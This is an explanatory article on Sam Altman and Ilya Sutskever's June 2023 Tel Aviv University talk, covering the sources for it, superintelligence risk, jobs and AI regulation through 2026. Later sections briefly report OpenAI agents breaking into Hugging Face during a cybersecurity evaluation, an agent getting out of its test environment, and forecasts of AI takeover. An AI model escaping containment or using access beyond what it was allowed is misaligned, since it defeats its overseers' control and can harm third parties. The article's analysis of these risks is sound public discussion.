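# Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever at Tel Aviv University, June 2023

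## The event, the speakers and the record of what was said

On Monday 5 June 2023, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever spoke for about an hour at Tel Aviv University. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. Nadav Cohen, of the university's school of computer science, questioned them in the Smolarz Auditorium, and then the audience asked questions. The conversation covered universities, jobs and regulation, and returned several times to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

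The organisers had overbooked the hall and withdrawn many tickets. According to ISRAEL21c's *'There's never been a better time to be an entrepreneur'*, the fullest eyewitness report, dozens of people still waited outside, hoping to get an empty seat or buy a ticket from someone. The audience included students, researchers, people from the technology industry and business leaders. When the floor opened for questions, dozens of them stood up and shouted for the microphone.

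Cohen started with the two men's biographies and OpenAI's lead over larger competitors. He then turned to what universities can still contribute to AI research and whether OpenAI should release its models openly. He named three dangers (lost jobs, hackers with very powerful tools, and a system that nobody can stop) and asked for a response to each. The three men then discussed regulation, followed by science, disease and climate change, and had a lighter exchange about the uses people had found for ChatGPT.

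The first question from the audience was whether openly available models could match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The second was why anyone who thinks AI is dangerous would build it, and whether OpenAI would obey regulation. The next questioner asked how OpenAI's internal models differed from those available to the public. Someone then raised Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. A student close to graduating asked whether a computer science degree would still lead to a good job in ten or fifteen years. The next question was how the two men would like history to remember them. This order comes from Longport's *OpenAI founder and chief scientist share the stage* (2023), an English machine translation of a Chinese text. It omits a question that ISRAEL21c's reporter heard from an 18-year-old,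 who asked what OpenAI looks for in young employees.

### The speakers

Altman told the audience that he had been a science fiction nerd as a child and had studied AI for a while at college, around 2004, when the field had achieved little. He dropped out to start a company. Longport is the only source for this part of the conversation. Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises young startups, from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). He, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory.

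Sutskever was born in Russia and lived in Jerusalem from the age of 5 to 16. He told the audience that he had studied at the Open University of Israel from 2000 to 2002. Gan-El, in *OpenAI's chief scientist*, the main English-language press report, places these studies after he left the country. That is unlikely, because *Safe Superintelligence seeks Tel Aviv talent*, a Globes article from June 2024, says he lived in Jerusalem until 2002. He was probably about 14 when he enrolled. The Globes article also says he graduated from the Open University, but the university's own *Interview to Ilya Sutzkever, developer of ChatGPT and OUI alumnus* says only that he began a computer science degree before moving to the University of Toronto.

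He spent ten years in Toronto and earned all his degrees there. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, credited that work with starting modern AI when he interviewed Sutskever the day after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 (*Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)*, 2023). After his doctorate, Sutskever co-founded a company that Google bought, and he worked at Google until an email from Altman led to the founding of OpenAI. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023) describes him as the leader of research there and one of the architects of the GPT models, the language models on which ChatGPT runs.

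Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board, which removed Altman in November 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*). Altman soon returned. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned offices in California and Tel Aviv.

### The tour and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, was drawing large audiences abroad. He spent about 24 hours in Israel on a tour that started in May. Tel Aviv University (2023) listed Toronto, Washington, Rio de Janeiro, Lagos, Lisbon, Madrid, Warsaw, Paris, London and Munich as earlier stops when it announced the visit. It described the tour as a chance to meet users, developers and decision-makers, whereas the Associated Press described it as "meant to promote his company" in *OpenAI boss heartened by talks with world leaders* (2023), a story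 carried by Newsday. In London, people queued for a 985-seat auditorium and met Altman with both protests and requests for selfies, according to Kahn (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk*. After Tel Aviv he went to Jordan, and by 7 June he was speaking in New Delhi.

At the end of May, both men had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cohen brought up Altman's signature on stage. The signing explains some of the tension in the hall, since the people building AI had come to discuss its benefits about six days after warning that it might cause human extinction.

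Altman and Sutskever met President Isaac Herzog that Monday morning. Altman spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu by phone but did not meet him, and Netanyahu's office denied reports that he had refused a meeting.

Coverage of the day often mixes up what Altman told Herzog with what he said at the university. He told Herzog that Israel would play a "huge role", which Scheer, in *OpenAI CEO sees 'huge' Israeli role in reducing risks from the technology*, reported for Reuters as a role in making AI safer. The fuller wording in Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Herzog meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* suggests that he meant a role in using the technology. Altman did talk about risks, but he then turned to the energy he saw in Israel for using the technology and its benefits, and he predicted the "huge role" in that same sentence. Scheer's report leaves out the words between the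 remarks on risk and the prediction. Australian Jewish News' *Israel will have 'huge role' to play in AI revolution* separates the Herzog meeting from the university event, where Altman said that Israel stood out for its "talent density" and the "relentlessness, drive, and ambition" of its entrepreneurs.

### Terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. OpenAI's stated aim is to build it for the benefit of humanity. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. The answer to the Roko's basilisk question defined it as a computer, or a cluster of them, that is smarter than anyone and does science and engineering faster than a large team of experienced people. That definition is available in English only in Longport's translation. Journalists tend to conflate the two terms. Globes called superintelligence a marketing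 term for AGI, and Meir Feder, who heads Tel Aviv University's centre for AI and data science, told the paper that no one really knows what it is. The difference mattered on stage because both speakers gave their gravest warnings about superintelligence and said explicitly that they did not mean the systems of 2023.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers fear that if alignment fails in a very capable system, no one could stop it, which is the third of Cohen's dangers.

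Anyone can download and run an open model because its developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as GPT-4, only through its owner's service. People on stage called open models "open source" and sometimes called closed models "private".

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Analytics India Magazine's *When Sam Altman was Stumped* quotes an audience member who asked what GPT-4's base model was like "before you lobotomised it", a reference to this second stage. In March 2023, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a good enough base model might surpass the people whose writing it imitates, because someone could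 ask it how a person of great insight would act, even if no such person exists.

### Recordings, transcripts and quotations

The university posted a video of the event on YouTube, and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was hosted by Tel Aviv University* (Canadian Friends of Tel Aviv University, 2023) links to it. The university's podcast channel also has an episode about the event. No reliable English transcript seems to be available, so most English quotations from the evening come from reporters' notes, and their versions differ.

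Some of the disagreements change the meaning. ISRAEL21c quotes Altman as saying that the world should treat the risk as "something that is going to happen in the next decade", which reads as a flat prediction. In Gan-El's report, he calls superintelligence "something that we may have to confront in the next decade", with an "if" before it. Gan-El's version is safer because Longport's translation also has the weaker form.

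Other differences are only in wording. The broadcaster Dror Globerman asked why OpenAI builds something it considers dangerous, and two outlets quote Altman's reply directly. *OpenAI CEO tells Israelis the pursuit of digital superintelligence*, an All Israel News opinion piece hostile to Altman, quotes him as saying "there's like, a moral duty" and "It won't work to stop it". Israel National News quotes him as saying "we have a moral duty" and "Stopping it won't work". The All Israel News version is probably closer to his actual words, since an editor is more likely to remove a "like" than add one.

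Reporters also attributed the same remark to different men. Gan-El has Sutskever calling it "a big mistake" to build a superintelligence that one cannot control, while *Sam Altman CEO of OPEN AI*, on the Israeli science site Hayadan, attributes the line to Altman. Longport's text does not name the speakers, but their remarks identify them. One person goes through Cohen's three dangers and ends with the "big mistake" remark. A second person agrees with that remark, talks about jobs and chess, and adds that he agrees with Ilya about the need for a new social contract. The second speaker must be Altman, to whom Hayadan also attributes the chess passage, so the "big mistake" remark is Sutskever's. Longport mistakenly places a "Moderator" label here, which turns the warning into a question from Cohen.

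It is harder to tell who gave the climate answer. Gan-El quotes Altman as saying that climate change would not be difficult for a superintelligence to address, while Analytics India Magazine and another Hayadan article credit the answer to Sutskever. Both accounts may be right, because Longport's text has a break between the short claim and the longer explanation of how it might work, so it looks as if Altman made the claim and Sutskever took over. Hayadan also attributes the phrase "mysteries of the universe" to Sutskever, but this is less convincing because Gan-El and ISRAEL21c both attribute it to Altman. In Longport's version, the phrase leads directly into a remark about curing all disease, which All Israel News also attributes to Altman.

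Longport's page remains the best guide to which subjects came up and when, but it is not reliable enough to quote. The software turned DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, into "Dolly", and the "secret sauce" that an audience member suspected in GPT-4 into a "secret source". Whole passages are missing, including Altman's praise of Israeli talent. There is little or nothing else in English for several exchanges, including the answers on Roko's basilisk, on studying computer science and on how history should remember the speakers, and the page is usable only for the gist of these.

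Jewish Business News' *Sam Altman Meets With Israel's President* (2023) wrongly places the talk on Thursday night. Tech Newsday's *Altman tips Israel for big role in AI risk mitigation* (2023) reports that Altman reassured a "crowd" about jobs during his conversation with Herzog, but he most likely made that remark on stage at the university.

The Globes article of June 2024, *לבנות את OpenAI מחדש* (Gilad, 2024), needs more care because it is the one that describes how the two men came across together. Its quotations appear to have been translated from English into Hebrew and back, and the "superintelligence" in Gan-El's report became "advanced AI" in the process. Gilad remembered Altman as busy selling the benefits and Sutskever as the more charismatic of the two, gesturing and warning of machines out of control. He was writing a year after the event, in the week that Sutskever announced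 a rival company, and the contrast fits that story well. Reports from June 2023 divide the roles less neatly. In them, Altman asks the world to prepare for superintelligence, and Sutskever tells Israeli developers to "go for it, just do it".

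## Superintelligence: the risks they named and their reasons for building it

An audience member asked how OpenAI dealt with Roko's basilisk, the imagined AI that punishes those who did not help build it. In Longport's translation, the speaker who replied said that OpenAI gave the basilisk little thought but was very concerned about superintelligence. A machine that outperforms large teams at science and engineering can also do AI research, and he said it could design the next version of the AI system.

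Suppose people need two years to build a better AI system, and the current system could do it in one. The new system is a better researcher than the old one, so it might need only six months to build its own successor. The intervals keep shrinking until something else limits the pace, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, writes of a potential "runaway loop".

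The same speed makes the machine useful and dangerous. If it could fit decades of medical research into a few years, it could do the same for weapons research, and people would have less and less time to check each system before it built the next. The speaker said the effects might be very good or very dangerous, and controlling such systems would take a lot of research. He then summarized four billion years of history, from the first self-replicating cell to mammals, writing and industry, ending with superintelligence, which he described as the ultimate challenge for humanity.

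### The ten-year horizon

Altman said that the world might have to confront superintelligence within a decade, or by mid-2033. The Associated Press reported that he warned of a superintelligence "that is not really well aligned" with society's needs. Fortune (2023) reported in November that Sutskever also thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years.

By late 2026, ten years looked slow to many forecasters. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's rival Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was already helping to design its successors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then shortened the forecasts of their group, the AI Futures Project. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably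 arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high, and they say that they published quickly and may have made errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many sceptics remain, but also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Altman's forecast of a decade, which sounded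 bold in the hall, is now one of the more cautious.

Meir Feder objected that no one really knows what superintelligence is, which would make any such date meaningless. He was commenting in June 2024 on Sutskever's new company, not replying to the talk. He told Globes that existing systems could write code or draw, but he would not call this intelligence. He took AGI to mean a machine that learns as people do, from a few examples instead of billions of documents, and thought nobody knew whether that was possible. He also thought AI needed only the usual safety measures for a new technology.

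Feder has a point about the definition given on stage, because "smarter than anyone" is too vague to test. The other half, about science and engineering, is easier to check, because one can compare a machine's scientific output with a team's without defining intelligence. His view of safety is harder to defend if the machine can also build its successor, since few other technologies can do that.

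### Jobs, chess and the demand for code

Sutskever answered Cohen's question about jobs first. He said AI could already do "chunks" of some jobs. Copilot, a programming assistant, could write functions for programmers, and image generators had taken over much of some artists' paid work. He expected new professions to appear after "a long period of economic uncertainty", and he wanted governments to "soften the blow" in the meantime. He was less sure about what would come later, saying only that one could argue that workers would still have things to do after human-level AI.

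Altman was more optimistic about the near future. The systems of 2023 were good at tasks but could not do most whole jobs, and he thought demand for work far exceeded what people could supply. In the long run, he expected some jobs to disappear and others to depend more on contact between people. His example was chess. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people said chess was finished, yet the game is now more popular than ever and hardly anyone watches two computers play.

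The analogy works for performers and perhaps for artists, whose audiences care who made the work, but less well for programmers, because most customers do not mind who wrote their software. Very few people can make a living from a popular game, too. Altman may have seen these limits, since he ended by agreeing with Sutskever that automation would require a new social and economic contract. Hayadan mentions government aid and retraining for people who lose their livelihoods, but gives no details.

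He was more precise about programmers, saying that if AI doubled their productivity, the world would want more than twice as much code. Employment would rise only if demand more than doubled. For example, if 100 programmers write 100 units of code and each becomes twice as productive, writing 250 units would take 125 programmers, but writing 150 would take only 75.

Productivity affects demand through price. If code costs half as much to produce and its price falls by half, demand will more than double only if its price elasticity is greater than 1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by more than 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, employment changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1). An elasticity of 1.5 gives about 41% more programmers, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives about 29% fewer.

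Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the productivity half of the claim in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. They compared developers' activity after they adopted AI tools with that of similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with agents that work in conversation with a programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

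Much of the gain disappeared before the software reached users. MIT Sloan reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The gap looks even wider when measured in lines of code. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for scarce human work. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

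The answer to Altman's sum depends on how output is measured. Productivity has more than doubled in commits, as he predicted, but has risen by only 30% in releases. By the second measure, demand would need to grow by only a little more than 30% to keep employment rising. The flat app use is a bad sign for demand, but it leaves out the software that companies write for themselves. The study follows the output of individual developers, so it cannot show whether employers hired more or fewer programmers. It supports Altman's remark that AI does tasks better than whole jobs, but does not settle his prediction about employment.

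### Misuse and loss of control

Cohen described a hacker who could do alone what had once taken thousands of people. Sutskever accepted the danger and said it extended to biology, where advanced AI could "cure all disease" or create a disease worse than any before it. These abilities go together because knowing how to stop a pathogen often also means knowing how to make one more harmful. He wanted rules for AI like those for other dangerous tools.

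The risk Cohen described, one person with the power of thousands, does not require superintelligence. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. They fall some way short of what Cohen described, but they are a step in that direction.

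Altman was still worried about biological risks from AI in February 2026. At a summit in New Delhi that month, he said that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and gave very capable, openly available biological models as an obvious example, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI’s Altman* (2026).

In Gan-El's report, Sutskever said little about a system that escapes its makers' control beyond "pretty bad" and the "big mistake" remark. Altman agreed completely with that remark, which is hard to dispute. Sutskever had said that the makers of superintelligence must know how to control it before they build it, but he gave no method for meeting this condition and no way to tell whether a company had met it.

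Sutskever had not filled the gap by July 2023, when he and a colleague were leading OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence. In an interview that month, he compared controlling such a system to preventing a nuclear reactor meltdown. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* points out that he went no further than the analogy. The analogy is limited because engineers understand how reactors work, and reactors don't make plans of their own.

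METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Those agents were far weaker than the machine Sutskever had in mind, yet OpenAI failed to keep them within bounds. Lifland and colleagues judge that AI companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher, and if that judgment is right, taking the next step would break Sutskever's own rule.

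### "Why keep developing it?"

Dror Globerman asked Altman and Sutskever why they were building something they considered dangerous, and whether they were not afraid for their own families. Altman called the question fair. In his reply, which All Israel News quotes at greatest length, he argued both that people have a moral duty to bring about the benefits of AI and that nobody can stop it.

To explain the moral duty, he asked the audience to imagine how people in the future would see the present. They would find it "barbaric" that anyone had lived in poverty, suffered from disease or gone without an excellent education, much as people now look back on life 500 or 1,000 years ago. Everyone in that future would live better than the best-off people of 2023.

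This is a good reason to want the technology eventually, but it doesn't help much in deciding how fast to build it. If it is delayed, people who could have had a cure will die without one, but rushing may make a catastrophe more likely. In a simple case where superintelligence would bring equal benefits every year for a century and a catastrophe would forfeit them all, waiting a year loses about 1% of the total. The wait is then worthwhile if the extra year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Someone who expects much less from a year of safety work, or who cares most about people who are ill today, should prefer speed. In his reported answer, Altman does not weigh the harm of delay against the risk of rushing.

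The case for speed is strongest if the benefits are large and close. Altman imagined asking an AI to help cure all disease and said that "we're not so far away from that". He was most excited about discoveries that people could not make without AI, and AI has since made such discoveries in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A day after the models found the proof, it was in a form that a computer could check.

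Progress in medicine is slower. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company gave an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring to the first patient in a large late-stage trial. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Better AI might design better drugs and trials, but patients would still need time to respond to treatment. "Not so far away" therefore looks much too hopeful for curing all disease, even though AI's scientific ability has grown about as fast as Altman suggested.

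The climate answer has a similar weakness. Sutskever proposed building a great deal of efficient carbon capture equipment, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and the energy supply to run it. In Longport's version, superintelligence would also make electricity and manufacturing cheap, and people could ask it to both design and build the equipment. Analytics India Magazine called this "fantastical thinking" and objected that many experts doubt carbon capture itself. That is a fair criticism of the technology in 2023, but Sutskever was assuming a machine that could improve it. The larger gap in his answer is political, because people would still have to decide who pays for the plants, where to put them and who runs them, though cheaper engineering would make those decisions easier.

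Training and running AI also takes a lot of energy. Popular Science's *Sam Altman* reports that Altman said in early 2024 that future AI would need a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, and adds that a growing body of research sets the energy used in training against AI's promised help with the climate. Altman replied, in a conversation that MIT Sloan reported that May, that using even 1% of the world's electricity for training would be "a massive win" if AI then found a way to clean energy or better carbon capture. Such a discovery would justify the energy use, but the emissions would come first, whether or not AI made the discovery.

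### Whether anyone could stop it

Altman also argued that AI is "unstoppable", so people have to manage the risk. According to Israel National News, he added that this risk was largely why he and his colleagues had founded OpenAI. The argument would make the moral duty almost irrelevant, because if superintelligence is coming anyway, people can only choose who builds it and how carefully.

Altman's claim that the pace of progress is beyond anyone's control does not fit easily with his proposal, earlier in the evening, for a world agency that would license the most powerful models and require them to pass safety tests, since such an agency could stop a model by refusing it a licence. He could hold both views if he meant only that one company or country cannot halt progress by stopping alone, which is plausible, since its rivals would carry on. But that is at least as good a reason for the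 rivals to agree to stop together as it is for OpenAI to keep building. OpenAI also led the field at the time, so it was helping to set that pace.

Such agreements have precedents. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear stockpiles and gave up certain tests and missiles, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading and in return allowed other countries to use nuclear power. These agreements show that rivals can limit a dangerous technology for decades. However, they came after the bomb, and a treaty on superintelligence would have to work before anyone had built it.

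By late 2026, more people wanted to try a pause. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their forecasts explicitly assume that nobody slows development much on purpose. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also called for a pause and thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. These examples show that people can expect superintelligence very soon without thinking it inevitable, though they don't prove that a pause would hold.

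### Sutskever's view in November 2025

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever at first planned to release nothing until his new company had built a safe superintelligence. By November 2025 he was less sure, and told Patel that he put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because even most people who work on AI cannot imagine a very powerful system until they see one. He expected companies to become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems began to feel powerful. He said that even if his company went straight for superintelligence, it would release the result in stages.

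Sutskever's idea of superintelligence had also changed. In Tel Aviv he had described a machine that already outdid teams of scientists. Now he described something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and who keeps learning at work. This is close to what Feder had said AI lacked. Sutskever thought that existing models still learned far less reliably than people do and that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He estimated that a system that could learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. METR's estimate a year later shows no sign so far that current methods are petering out.

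Sutskever also suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than making it care about humans alone, since the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans would count for very little. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, but he was not sure how.

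## Regulation and OpenAI's own incentives

Altman thought it "would be a mistake to put heavy regulation on the field right now", because that would slow innovation and its benefits. But if the world was heading toward superintelligence, he wanted a global organisation that could test and audit models. "We do the same thing for nuclear power," he said, according to Gan-El.

Altman did most of the talking about policy in Tel Aviv, but he, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had published the proposal together two weeks earlier in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).

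### The inspection threshold

The three men wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as the computing power used to train or run a model. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of these rules, and individual countries could then make them law.

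OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" proposed that companies and open-source projects be free to build models below a capability threshold without licences or audits. It likened the risks of 2023's systems to those of other internet technologies. It said the proposed agency should concentrate on existential risk and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. It also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year.

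Some of these ideas predated the Tel Aviv talk. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had called for independent audits before release and for governments to have insight into large training runs. Altman had also asked for an agency to license large models, as Quartz reported in 2023.

Critics suspected OpenAI, which was in the lead, of asking for rules that would hold back its competitors. The exemption for smaller projects partly addresses this suspicion. A better objection is that the proposal would not have restricted OpenAI at the time, since its own products were also below the threshold. The proposal gave no figure for the threshold, so nobody could work out when OpenAI would cross it.

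### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Much of its inspectors' work is accounting. A plant declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors check the figures by weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. They also seal stores, leave cameras running between visits and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, so inspectors know roughly how large a discrepancy has to be to matter.

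Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Few factories can make them, and the data centres that house them use too much electricity to hide easily. This is why OpenAI's proposal focused on tracking compute and energy. An inspector could estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

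However, a company can use the same chips to train a model one day and run one for customers the next, so counting chips shows only what the company could have done with them. The trained model is a file, and if a thief copied it, no inventory would show anything missing.

Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year. The training compute needed may have fallen more slowly, but if it fell even tenfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take only 10^24 two years later, well under the European threshold. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more of the small developers whom Altman wanted to leave alone.

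Testing the models themselves would avoid some of these problems, but a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Plutonium is easier to deal with because its properties, unlike a model's behavior, don't depend on how someone tests it.

The comparison also makes the IAEA sound stronger than it is. National regulators license reactors, and the agency cannot shut one down. It inspects only what governments have agreed to let it inspect. Israel, where Altman was speaking, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors see only part of its nuclear programme. An agency that could restrict the release of an AI model would have powers the IAEA has never had.

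### Capped profit and the Facebook comparison

Globerman also asked whether OpenAI would obey regulation that hurt it or try to get around it, as he thought Mark Zuckerberg had done at Facebook. Altman said it would obey. He spoke of the "superpowers" of incentives, according to Analytics India Magazine, and said that Facebook's "very well-meaning people" had worked under a bad incentive structure. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits to balance its need for money, mostly for compute, with its mission. Altman credited Sutskever with the idea that the founders should try to "feel the AGI" as they designed the company.

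The cap dated from 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

A cap that high does little to reduce the pressures Altman described at Facebook, because it matters only if the company becomes enormously profitable. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold still wants it to grow twentyfold, just as a Facebook shareholder would. The stronger safeguard was the nonprofit's board, which had no duty to maximise investors' returns and could dismiss the chief executive.

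### OpenAI's record with regulators

In 2022, OpenAI lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not in themselves count as "high risk". *Time* magazine reported this about two weeks after the talk. In London in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, then withdrew the threat within days. The lobbying and the threat fit poorly with his promise in Tel Aviv to "warmly embrace" regulation, although they were consistent with his opposition to heavy rules for existing systems, and a company can lobby against a rule and still obey it.

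A California bill, SB 1047, was a harder test because it targeted frontier models, much as Altman had recommended, applying only to those that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules, and the governor vetoed it.

In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Facebook's owner, Meta, refused. In this case, at least, the contrast Altman had drawn with Facebook was accurate.

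OpenAI dropped the cap on returns in October 2025, when it converted its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. In May 2025, Altman had told staff that the cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. More competition also means more pressure to cut corners, and Altman had told the Tel Aviv audience that OpenAI's structure would help with that problem.

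Elon Musk asked a court to undo the reorganisation, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In May 2026 a jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, and DW reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, which would bring its incentives even closer to Facebook's.

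### From inspectors to shared standards

In November 2025, OpenAI's policy still treated superintelligence separately from most AI development, but it no longer included the world inspectorate. The company wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and open-source models, and no "50-state patchwork" of American laws. For superintelligence, it expected to work with the executive branches of several governments and their AI safety institutes.

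The institutes were also central to the standards OpenAI proposed in September 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that the company wanted them to help set common rules for classifying, tracking and reporting safety incidents. Altman took the proposal to the UN Security Council two days later. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control, and that common standards would let countries verify compliance. This was stricter than the 2023 proposal in one respect, because a company would have to make its case before training.

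On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to prove that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. In 2023 they and Sutskever had argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

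Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it a one-in-five chance has a score of 5. Perplexity is in one way a better trigger than compute, because it measures the model rather than the machines. But the score depends on the text used, and later training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The inspectors were the most concrete part of the 2023 plan, and nothing has replaced them.

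OpenAI's conduct that autumn gives some support to Altman's promise to accept rules that hurt. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent got out of its test environment. But OpenAI, not a regulator, decided to pause and when to resume. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for the industry to "pace the frontier".

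### The law in December 2026

No world body seems to have the power to inspect an AI company's systems. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission, which can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act, but only those that companies offer in the EU. The American and Chinese governments have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Donald Trump told the UN in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Inspectors could not enter most of the leading laboratories without American consent.

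Congress has not created such an agency either, though members have proposed three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the lightest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, from July, aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two.

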